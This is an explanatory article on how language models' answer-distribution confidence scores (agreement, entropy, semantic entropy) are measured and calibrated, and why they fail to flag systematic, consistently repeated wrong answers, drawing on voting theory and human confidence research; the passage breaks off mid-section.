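# When a language model's answer distribution stops predicting whether it is right

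## What are answer-distribution confidence measures, and how are they judged?

A large language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, normally picking each by a weighted random draw, so it may give different answers to the same question. Researchers use this variability to gauge reliability. They treat an answer as probably right if the model gives it on nearly every attempt, and treat all the answers as doubtful if they change from one attempt to the next. A system can then show users the answers that score well and withhold the rest or pass them to a person for checking.

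Answer-distribution confidence measures depend only on how consistent a model's answers are, so they work when its mistakes vary but are misleading when it consistently favors one wrong answer.

### The answer distribution

An answer distribution is the set of probabilities that a model will give each possible final answer to a question, with the prompt and sampling settings held fixed. The most probable answer is called the modal answer. Changing the prompt's wording can change the distribution, and so can changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is.

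One way to obtain the answer distribution is to read it from the model's output probabilities. This is easy for a multiple-choice question answered with a single letter, because the distribution is the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, rescaled to add up to one. Free text is harder because different strings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", can give the same answer, and their probabilities have to be added together. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the probability of a final answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are too many to list. Many commercial services also don't reveal the output probabilities.

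Repeated sampling avoids these obstacles. One asks the model the question n times, extracts the final answer from each reply, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. The share of replies in each group estimates the model's probability of giving that answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, for example, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 replies per question. Where simple text matching was not enough, they used a second language model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer.

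### The measures, with an example

Suppose a model puts probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 on options A to D. Write p(a) for the probability of answer a.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | largest p(a) | 0.90 |
| Top-two margin | largest p(a) minus second largest | 0.85 |
| Entropy | −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a) | about 0.62 bits |

Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. Each option contributes its probability times the logarithm of one over that probability, which here gives 0.137 + 0.216 + 0.152 + 0.113. The result is zero when all the probability lies on one answer, and it reaches its highest value, 2 bits for four options, when all are equally likely. High entropy therefore means low confidence. (Some papers use the natural logarithm, which turns 0.62 into 0.43.)

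The three measures usually move together, but not always. If a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, the maximum is 0.50, the margin is zero and the entropy is 1 bit. If it instead puts 0.50 on one answer and splits the rest evenly over three others, the maximum stays at 0.50, but the margin rises to 0.33, which suggests more confidence, and the entropy rises to 1.79 bits, which suggests less.

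When confidence is measured from samples instead of probabilities, agreement usually replaces the maximum probability. Agreement, also called self-consistency, is the share of samples that give the most frequent answer. According to *Mirror-Consistency* (2024), it is the most common sample-based score.

For free text there is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, computed in three steps. They sampled ten replies to a question. They then put two replies in the same group if each logically implied the other in the context of the question, and they left that judgement to a language model. Finally they added up the probabilities within each group and took the entropy over groups:

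SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c), where P(c) is the total probability of all replies with meaning c.

A simpler variant uses the share of samples in each group instead of the token probabilities. If four of ten replies read "Paris", three "It's Paris" and three "The capital of France is Paris", the entropy over exact strings is 1.57 bits, which would suggest that the model is very unsure. The semantic entropy is zero because all ten replies mean the same thing and so fall into one group.

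### What a limited number of samples does to the estimate

If a model gives an answer with probability p, the share of n independent samples with that answer has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For p = 0.90, the standard error is 0.095 with 10 samples, 0.042 with 50 and 0.021 with 200. Halving the standard error requires four times as many samples.

Agreement also overestimates the top answer's true probability on average. Suppose two answers each have a true probability of 0.50, and we draw two samples. Half the time the samples match and agreement is 1; otherwise it is 0.50. The average is 0.75 rather than 0.50 because the same samples both choose the winner and measure its share. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, treat this as a case of the winner's curse. They correct for it by picking the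 modal answer on one batch of samples and measuring its share on a separate batch. This estimate is slightly too low on average, since the first batch sometimes picks an answer that is not the true mode. Both errors shrink as n grows, and they shrink much faster when the margin between the top two answers is wide.

Small samples also distort entropy estimates. Five samples can split in only seven ways (all alike, four against one, and so on), so the estimate can take only seven values. In the 0.90 example, all five samples are A about 59% of the time, and the estimated entropy is then zero instead of 0.62 bits. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) considers five samples enough for structured tasks, because most of the information lies in whether the samples disagree at all. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) estimates semantic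 entropy by starting from a prior belief about how many meanings a question allows and how the probability spreads over them. Its method needed 41% fewer samples to detect wrong answers as well as Farquhar and colleagues' method.

All these scores describe what a model does over many attempts, whereas stated (or "verbalized") confidence is a figure such as "80%" that the model writes in its reply. P(True) requires a further question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of the reply "True" as the confidence.

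### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores can be judged on calibration and discrimination. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a score as calibrated if, among all answers with confidence p, a fraction p are correct, for every p from 0 to 1. For example, of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, even if the scores don't match the observed rates of correct answers.

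Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of the mismatch. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

If a bin holds 20 answers with an average confidence of 0.85 and 12 of them are right, its accuracy is 0.60 and its gap is 0.25. Small differences in ECE between papers mean little because papers calculate it differently. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues used bins with equal numbers of answers, and Nakkiran and colleagues used a smoothed version of the measure.

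ECE can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose a bin at 0.80 mixes arithmetic questions, all answered correctly, with an equal number of trick questions on which the model is right 60% of the time. Overall accuracy in the bin is 0.80 and the gap is zero, though the score is wrong for both kinds of question. (Multicalibration, a stricter standard, requires the match within each group.)

The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones. Halving every score would ruin calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

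The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A confidence of 0.9 gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

A confidence score can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. A score that assigns 0.50 to every answer is perfectly calibrated but can't separate right answers from wrong ones. A score that assigns 0.99 to each right answer and 0.95 to each wrong one separates them perfectly but is badly calibrated, because none of the answers given 0.95 are right.

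| Score | ECE (ten equal bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 for every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 if right, 0.95 if wrong | 0.47 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to trust. The other score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but its values, read as probabilities, predict about 97 correct answers when only 50 are correct. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in a simulation with 100,000 questions of varying difficulty. A constant confidence of 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50. A score randomly set to 0 or 1, with probabilities based on the question's difficulty, had an ECE of 0.33 but an AUROC of 0.67. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a score is useful.

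### Recalibration

Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. Recalibration uses questions with known answers to fit a map from the raw score to a probability of being correct, then applies that map to scores on new questions, without changing the model. Guo and colleagues compared several such maps. Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with the accuracy observed in that bin. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the raw score rises. Platt scaling passes the score through an S-shaped curve with a fitted slope and shift.

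Temperature scaling has one parameter, T. It divides the model's logits (the raw numbers that are then converted into probabilities) by T. A T above 1 flattens the distribution, so at T = 2.5 the 0.90 on option A falls to about 0.56. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the order of the options stays the same, so accuracy cannot fall. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues used T = 2.5 on a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies people prefer. The model's calibration had looked very poor, and the adjustment largely repaired it on three sets of questions. They warned at the time that heavier training of this kind might do damage that temperature scaling could not undo.

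In the table above, recalibration would turn the 0.99 into 1 and the 0.95 into 0, making the second score perfect. It could not improve the flat score, because it gives answers with the same score the same probability. Guo and colleagues also assumed that new questions come from the same distribution as the ones used for fitting, so a map fitted on trivia questions is not guaranteed to work on medical ones.

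### Why researchers adopted these measures

Agreement among sampled answers first attracted attention as a way to get more answers right. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models reason through each problem many times and took a majority vote over the final answers. They hypothesized that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while faulty ones lead to different answers. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The results and models are old, but agreement is still used as a measure of confidence for the same reason. A majority vote can raise accuracy only if the wrong answers differ from one another often enough.

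In the same year, Kadavath and colleagues tested the corresponding idea about uncertainty, that a model's answers vary when it is making them up. They drew 200 answers per question and estimated the entropy of their distribution. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, average entropy was lower for the questions the model answered correctly. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, entropy predicted correctness less well as the models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked.

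Semantic entropy was developed to address a milder form of that problem, variation in wording. Farquhar and colleagues reported that its AUROC averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of tasks and models, against 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for P(True). The models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, all long since superseded. In July 2026 Arana and colleagues reported AUROCs for plain answer entropy on somewhat newer commercial models, from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used only 130 prompts per model, and the GPT-4o figure rests on few errors. Answer entropy did far better on instructions with a checkable format (0.96) than on multiple-choice questions (0.66) or mathematics (0.68).

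Nakkiran and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect calibration. Training penalizes a base model, one that has only learned to predict text, whenever it assigns low probability to what comes next. If the model put 70% probability on answers that were right 60% of the time, moving some probability away from those answers would lower the penalty, and training tends to find improvements that simple. The argument holds only if the model can, in effect, predict its own spread of answers before it writes the first word. In more than 650 experiments, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Many models with further training as assistants, the kind most people use, were not, and were typically overconfident. Written-out reasoning worsened calibration on mathematics even in base models.

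### Scatter and systematic bias

Farquhar and colleagues wrote that semantic entropy can catch confabulations, their term for arbitrary errors that depend only on the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. They wrote that semantic entropy does not address cases in which a model is consistently wrong, for example because its training data contained a common misconception or because its reasoning fails systematically.

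This is the statistical distinction between noise and bias. Scattered errors show up as disagreement between samples. Systematic bias is a stable tendency to favour a particular wrong answer on a question or type of question, and more sampling does not remove it. In the 0.90 example, A could still be wrong. If the right answer is C, a thousand more samples will only estimate the 0.90 on A more precisely. In the extreme case, called a self-consistent error, the model gives the same wrong answer on every sample.

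In their semantic-sampling framework, Wang, Xiao and their co-authors estimate the true probability of the most likely meaning, which they describe as "an agreement quantity, not a correctness quantity". This probability can equal 1 while every sample is wrong, so whether it matches accuracy has to be measured. They drew 50 replies per question from five commercial models on three sets of open-ended questions, used a language model to group the replies by meaning, and graded each reply against a reference answer.

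Agreement matched accuracy poorly. Its ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.67 over the 15 pairings of model and question set, even with the held-out batch that removes the winner's curse. Agreement still did better than stated confidence in 12 of the 15. One exception was Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where average agreement was 0.835 and accuracy was 0.482. The difference of 0.353 accounts for nearly all of the ECE, so agreement must have exceeded accuracy in nearly every bin. The held-out batch lowered the ECE only from 0.353 to 0.345, so too few samples cannot explain the error.

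## Why can the shape of the distribution not reveal a systematic error?

When a model consistently favors a wrong answer, its answer distribution can have exactly the same shape as the distribution for a question it gets right, differing only in which answer has the high probability.

### Voting converges on the modal answer

A majority vote over n samples returns whichever answer came up most often. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, proved that this is almost certain to be the modal answer once n is large enough. Write δ for the gap between the two highest probabilities and |A| for the number of possible answers. Then

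P(vote misses the modal answer) ≤ |A| × exp(−nδ²/2).

The bound comes from a running count that adds 1 for each sample that gives the modal answer, subtracts 1 for each that gives the runner-up, and ignores the rest. The count rises by δ per sample on average. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent draws strays from its expected value, puts the chance that the count is at or below zero after n samples at no more than exp(−nδ²/2). The same limit holds for less probable answers, because the modal answer leads them by more on average, so multiplying by |A| bounds the chance that any other answer ties or beats the modal one.

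In the earlier example, with 0.90 on A and 0.05 on B, δ is 0.85 and 17 samples bring the bound under 1%. If δ were 0.10, it would take about 1,200. Many samples are necessary when two answers are nearly tied. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that a vote over 1/δ² samples or fewer can then miss the more probable answer a fixed fraction of the time.

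Wu and colleagues' proof does not refer to the correct answer. As the number of samples grows, accuracy over a set of questions therefore settles at the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is correct. Accuracy did level off in this way in their experiments, which used mathematics models from 2024 and earlier.

Voting lowers accuracy on questions where the model's most probable answer is wrong. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, proved that if any wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the chance that the vote is right falls to zero as the number of samples grows. For example, if a model gives the right answer 45% of the time and the same wrong answer 55% of the time, a vote over 15 samples is right about 35% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples about 16%.

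Yu and colleagues had seen this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on problem 3 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The correct answer was 4, but the model gave 2 more often. Accuracy on that problem fell as they raised the number of samples towards 30, while on problems 1 and 5 it rose and then levelled off. They ran only five trials per problem, so the curves are rough, but the decline fits the theorem.

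Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call majority voting a "mode amplifier" and conclude that certifying accuracy requires some questions with known answers. For the two small models they tested, wrong answers outvoted correct ones on more than a quarter of the competition mathematics problems in one set. Using 659 grade-school problems with graded answers, they could guarantee at 95% confidence that their chosen voting procedure for gpt-4.1-mini had an error rate below 10.9%. The error rate on fresh problems was 3.9%. The guarantee applies to the average over problems of the same kind, not to any single answer.

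Repeated sampling can identify a model's single most probable answer without graded questions. *CITE* (2026) gives a rule for when to stop sampling and declare that answer at a chosen error rate. This is a weaker claim than that the answer is correct, and the paper distinguishes the two.

### Swapping the labels leaves the scores unchanged

Consider two multiple-choice questions whose right answer is A in both cases.

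| | A | B | C | D | Maximum | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 bits |
| Model is wrong | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 bits |

The scores are identical because each formula treats the probabilities as an unlabelled list. The maximum is the largest number, whichever answer it belongs to. Entropy adds one term per answer, and the order of the terms makes no difference. In symbols, if σ is any reordering of the k answers, then

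f(p₁, …, p_k) = f(p_σ(1), …, p_σ(k)).

The same holds for semantic entropy, which is computed over meanings instead of strings, and for any combination of these scores. Even a neural network given the full list of probabilities, sorted from largest to smallest, would receive the same input for both questions and so have to return the same output.

Recalibration cannot separate the two questions either, since it gives answers with the same score the same probability.

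This argument applies only to questions whose answer distributions have the same shape, so shape may still be informative on average. If a model's systematic errors tended to have lower peaks than its correct answers, entropy would still help detect some of them, and how often that happens has to be measured. But the scores leave out which answer the model gave, and someone would need to know that to discount an answer the model overuses.

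### Vote shares need something to compare them with

Keeping the labels is not enough by itself. Suppose 60% of a group votes for A. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, point out that this is weak evidence for A if 80% would have voted for A had it been true. Bayes' rule makes the point exact:

odds on A after the vote = odds before × P(these votes if A is true) / P(these votes if A is false).

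The probability a language model puts on answer A should affect the odds that A is true only through the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the model giving that probability if A is true divided by the chance if A is false. If the model would put 0.90 on A in either case, the ratio is 1 and the 0.90 should not change anyone's estimate of whether A is true.

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the classic argument for majority voting, rules out this difficulty by assumption. It assumes that each voter picks the better of two options with a probability above one half, and the majority then becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. McCoy and Prelec make a weaker assumption, that evidence for A is more common when A is true than when B is true. Evidence for A can then be more common than evidence for B whichever is true.

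For example, suppose A and B are equally likely at the start, and evidence for A reaches 80% of people if A is true and 70% if B is true. A person who receives it should give A a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%, and vote for A. If B is true, 70% of voters get it wrong, even though all of them are rational. An outsider who knew both percentages could still recover the truth, because 70 votes out of 100 for A are about 17 times as likely if B is true as if A is.

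Asking voters how confident they are can fail to solve the problem, even when every voter reasons perfectly. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) shows this with a counterexample that models two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't; Harrisburg is) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is).

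| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" before any private evidence | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share voting yes if "yes" is true | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share voting yes if "no" is true | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Correct answer | no | yes |
| Actual share voting yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of yes voters | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of no voters | 5/6 | 5/6 |

The votes and confidences are the same for both questions, but the correct answers are opposite, so no formula that uses only votes and confidences can get both right. McCoy and Prelec add that this holds for questions with any number of options, even if voters report a full set of probabilities.

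### The surprisingly popular answer

To solve this, Prelec and colleagues also ask each voter to predict what share of the others will vote yes. They then choose the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

A yes voter on the Philadelphia question gives "yes" a probability of 2/3 and therefore expects a yes share of 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3, or about 86%. The same calculation for a no voter, who is 5/6 sure of "no", gives about 71%. The average prediction across all voters is 81%, but only 67% vote yes, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct. On the Columbia question, yes voters predict 50% and no voters 25%, for an average of 42%. The actual yes share of 67% is well above that, so the rule correctly picks "yes".

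The method works because every prediction is a weighted average of two vote shares, the one expected if "yes" is true and the one expected if "no" is true. The actual share is one of those two. Since each answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false, the true answer's actual share is always higher than its predicted share. A vote count alone provides no predicted share for this comparison.

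The theorem assumes a large group of voters who reason by Bayes' rule, report honestly, and agree on how common each kind of evidence would be in either case. Voters who find the prediction too hard and guess 50:50 do little damage, because they only push the result back towards the ordinary majority. Dishonest predictions are more serious, because someone could promote an answer by predicting few votes for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest a payment scheme that rewards truthful replies. The rule also depends on the voters' evidence, so if that evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong.

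The rule still helped when applied to real people, who are not ideal reasoners. Over 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where the rule could correct little because people usually predicted a nearly even split.

The art questions also show that voting can amplify a shared bias. Most people assume an unfamiliar artwork is cheap, because most are. The average art professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority vote of the professionals did so only 10% of the time.

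The guarantee does not automatically extend to repeated samples from one language model. Prelec and colleagues' voters each hold separate evidence, so a minority may vote differently because it knows something the others don't. Samples from one model share the same weights and prompt, so an unusual answer need not reflect better information. Graded past answers could supply the comparison instead, by showing how often the model's samples reach 90% agreement when it is right and when it is wrong.

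### How a mix of questions can reverse the signal

People usually judge a confidence score over many questions at once, so the result depends on the mix of questions. In an invented example, a model answers ordinary questions and trap questions, and 75% of each kind get high agreement. Its accuracy is as follows.

| | High agreement | Low agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 95% | 50% |
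| Trap questions | 10% | 40% |

On trap questions, the model usually favors one tempting wrong answer, so high agreement mostly means that its answers agree on that one. When agreement is low, other answers, including the right one, still have a chance.

Let t be the share of trap questions in the mix. Because high agreement is equally common in both families, traps also make up a share t of the high-agreement questions and a share t of the low-agreement ones. The pooled accuracies are therefore

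high agreement: 0.95(1 − t) + 0.10t = 0.95 − 0.85t

low agreement: 0.50(1 − t) + 0.40t = 0.50 − 0.10t.

| Trap share t | Accuracy at high agreement | Accuracy at low agreement | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 50% | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 78% | 48% | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 61% | 46% | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 44% | 44% | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 27% | 42% | 0.43 |
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 0.31 |

At t = 0.2 agreement is still a useful signal, but at t = 0.6 it is useless. Above 0.6 it is reversed, so a user would do better to trust the low-agreement answers. Yet the model gives high agreement to exactly 75% of the questions in every row, so no one could tell the top row from the bottom one using the agreement scores alone.

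Setting the two formulas equal gives the crossover. Accuracy is 45 points higher at high agreement than at low agreement on ordinary questions, but 30 points lower on traps, so agreement stops predicting accuracy when the trap share t is 45 / (45 + 30) = 0.6. The signal can reverse only if accuracy on traps is lower at high agreement than at low. If the model scored 10% on traps at either level of agreement, a growing trap share would weaken the signal but never reverse it.

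Recalibration on one mix of questions works only while that mix lasts. A map fitted when traps are a fifth of the questions (t = 0.2) would assign 0.78 to every high-agreement answer, but if t later rose to 0.6, only 44% of those answers would be right. Even at t = 0.2, 0.78 fits neither family of questions, since high-agreement answers are right 10% of the time on traps and 95% of the time on the other family. Traps produce 82% of the wrong high-agreement answers in that mix. Knowing which family a question belonged to would show which rate applies.

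### The same reversal in people

Psychologists found this pattern in human confidence long before anyone studied it in language models. In 1975 Asher Koriat asked people to match pairs of opposites in foreign languages with their English meanings. For example, they had to decide which of "chou" and "mei" meant "beautiful" and which meant "ugly". The participants had never heard of some of the languages. They still guessed right 58% of the time, and their accuracy rose from 54% on what they called wild guesses to 66% on the guesses they felt best about. It was unclear how people could tell good guesses from bad ones in a language they did not know.

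Koriat concluded in a 1976 follow-up that people could not tell which of their guesses were right. The follow-up included many word pairs that most people get wrong, and people were more confident in the popular guess whether it was right or wrong. Confidence had seemed to track accuracy in 1975 only because the popular guess was usually right.

Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, repeated the test with general knowledge. Forty-one students answered 105 two-option questions and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat had deliberately included misleading questions, and afterwards sorted all the questions by whether at least 28 students had chosen the same answer. The last column below gives the gamma correlation between confidence and accuracy, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means that students tended to give wrong answers with more confidence than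 right ones.

| Questions | Number | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear majority right | 35 | 80.6% | 77.8% | +0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 52.6% | 65.0% | +0.04 |
| Clear majority wrong | 13 | 22.9% | 69.2% | −0.24 |

The students answered every question twice, a small human version of repeated sampling. On questions that most students got wrong, they still repeated 83.7% of their first answers, not much less than the 89.8% on questions that most got right. They repeated wrong answers more often than right ones on the questions most got wrong, and the reverse was true on the questions most got right. On every kind of question, they were more confident in the answers they repeated.

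There were only 13 misleading questions, and majorities on them were generally smaller, so Koriat matched each with a question on which a similar share of students had agreed on the right answer. The reversal remained, but the popular answer's confidence advantage was 15.8 percentage points when it was right and only 4.8 points when it was wrong. The students' confidence was therefore a slightly better guide to correctness than popularity alone, but it was still higher for the wrong answer when that answer was popular.

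To explain such results, Koriat proposed a self-consistency model. A person facing a question draws a few cues from memory, picks the answer that most of them support, and feels more confident the more the cues agree. People with similar experience draw on much the same stock of cues, so an answer that wins easily for one person will win for most others, and people will be more confident in more popular answers. Sampling a language model closely resembles this process. In both cases, confidence reflects how consistently the draws favor one answer, so a biased stock of cues biases both the choice and the confidence.

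*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) brings together 16 experiments that allowed the same comparison, 11 of them from the same laboratory. They covered general knowledge, geography, line lengths, areas of shapes, predictions of other people's choices, and memory for words and sentences. All 16 showed the crossover, though the evidence is weaker in two of them, which had only four items that most people got wrong. The dividing line is not exactly 50%. In two of the memory experiments, people were right on 56–57% of the misleading words but were still more confident when they were wrong.

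Koriat then ran a new experiment with 120 students and 124 two-option items. The items were chosen so that most people got one half right and most got the other half wrong, with majorities of about the same size. Accuracy was 68.6% on the items the majority got right and 31.0% on those it got wrong, but average confidence was almost identical, at 70.0% and 69.8%.

| Items | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|
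| Majority right (62) | 0.600 |
| Majority wrong (62) | 0.432 |
| All 124 | 0.516 |

Mixing the two halves equally nearly eliminated the signal, much as expected from the invented example. When Koriat scored the popular answer as correct, the AUROC over all 124 items rose to 0.591. Confidence plotted against accuracy formed a U, lowest for items that split people evenly and higher for items that nearly everyone got right or nearly everyone got wrong.

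Koriat still defends relying on how consistent one's thoughts feel, because misleading questions are rare unless an experimenter seeks them out. When Koriat drew questions at random from natural sets, such as which of two European countries is larger, people got nearly 80% right, and on one such test the AUROC of their confidence was 0.674. Koriat calls the habit a "bounded" heuristic, meaning a low-effort rule that works in the environment where it developed, and considers a few confident mistakes a minor drawback. In the invented example, this amounts to claiming that t is low in everyday life.

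That defense depends on the assumption about everyday life, which the experiments cannot test because Koriat chose the misleading items on purpose. It also does little to help someone who meets a run of misleading questions. In one of Koriat's earlier studies, people who bet on their answers to misleading items staked more on their wrong answers than on their right ones, and they lost money.

The mechanism is also uncertain. Other psychologists attribute the reversal to people trusting vivid or complete memories, or to misleading items that closely resemble what a person has stored. Koriat acknowledges that all these accounts predict more confidence in more probable choices, so we can't tell from the crossover alone which is correct. Some people also simply know an answer. One of the misleading questions in the 2008 experiment asked whether Sydney or Canberra was the capital of Australia,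 and a participant later told Koriat that he had got it right because he had lived in Canberra for most of his life. Confidence based on such knowledge does track the truth, and Koriat suggests this may be why the AUROC over all 124 items was slightly above 0.5.

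## How often are unanimous or near-unanimous answers wrong?

Recent studies have found that between about 6% and 70% of high-agreement answers are wrong. The lowest rate came from strong models on finance questions, and the highest from a small model on graduate-level science.

A different rate, the share of a model's errors that are high-agreement answers, measures the fraction of mistakes that someone who trusted consistent answers would miss. It can be large even when few high-agreement answers are wrong.

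### Strong models on finance questions

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions, mostly multiple-choice questions from professional exams. They changed each question in up to ten ways, for example by shuffling the options, rewording the question or translating it, rather than repeating the same prompt. For each kind of change, they made three versions and calculated a consistency score by comparing the answers to these with the answer to the original. The score is 1 when all four answers match and 0 when they all differ. They counted 0.8 or more as high.

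| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High consistency | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low consistency | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones. But nearly 90% of all answers were consistent, so they still accounted for 60% of the errors. Keeping only the consistent answers would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

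Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 1.0 reduced the share of all answers that were both consistent and wrong only from 7.2% to 5.05%. Zhang and colleagues take this small drop as a sign that the errors are deeply fixed, but the scoring formula explains much of it. The score is one minus the entropy of the four answers divided by its maximum, so one differing answer lowers it to 0.59. Only unanimous answers therefore pass any cut-off from 0.6 to 1, and moving the cut-off within that range should change almost nothing. A separate check found identical wrong answers in only 77.7% of the high-consistency errors, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.

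The table also has far fewer independent cases than entries. Its 23,170 entries come from only 800 questions, so one misconception can appear dozens of times.

### Hard science questions

High agreement is much less reassuring on questions that a model often gets wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course collected the answers, drawing 50 samples per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

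Majority answers with higher agreement tended to be right more often in all 12 combinations of model, prompt style and question set, but the relationship was loose. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It was lowest on both question sets for the full-size GPT-4.1, even though that model had the highest average agreement on GPQA, at 0.89.

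GPT-4.1 reached agreement of at least 0.8 on 77% of its GPQA runs, and 48% of the majority answers in those runs were wrong. Interpreting that 48% requires the overall error rate. The last column below is an approximation calculated from the other three.

| Model on GPQA | Wrong overall | Agreement of 0.8 or more | Wrong among these | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 65% |
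| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% | 62% |

GPT-4.1's error rate was 48% when agreement was high, only slightly lower than its overall rate of 52%. The mini model with step-by-step reasoning had an error rate of 28% when agreement was high, compared with 42% overall.

Many of these errors recurred when other people ran the same question. On 28% of the GPQA questions, everyone who ran GPT-4.1 got agreement of at least 0.8 with at most 30% of the samples correct. Often only two or three people had run a question, but each wrote their own prompts, so one person's wording is unlikely to explain the errors.

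The data are seriously limited because the participants may have shared code and nobody recorded the exact model versions or run dates. Ding therefore reran 48 GPQA questions on recorded versions, with 20 samples each. GPT-4.1 again had higher average agreement than the mini model (0.89 against 0.82) but the same accuracy (48%). The differences in calibration and correlation were in the same direction as before, but were too small to distinguish from chance with so few questions. Some GPQA questions may have wrong answer keys, and part of the agreement reflects a preference for certain option positions. In a similarly small check on three Claude models, 20% to 43% of their high-agreement answers were wrong.

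In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sorted answers to hard science questions by agreement. In the highest-agreement group, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for a Qwen model and 28.6% for a small Llama model. The Llama model was more accurate in its low-agreement group, a reversal that a large share of trap questions would produce.

### Errors that never vary

A stricter approach counts only the errors that a model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) first generated a "greedy" answer, made by picking the most probable token at each step. If that answer was wrong, they drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and inconsistent if any differed. As in semantic entropy, two answers counted as meaning the same thing if each implied the other.

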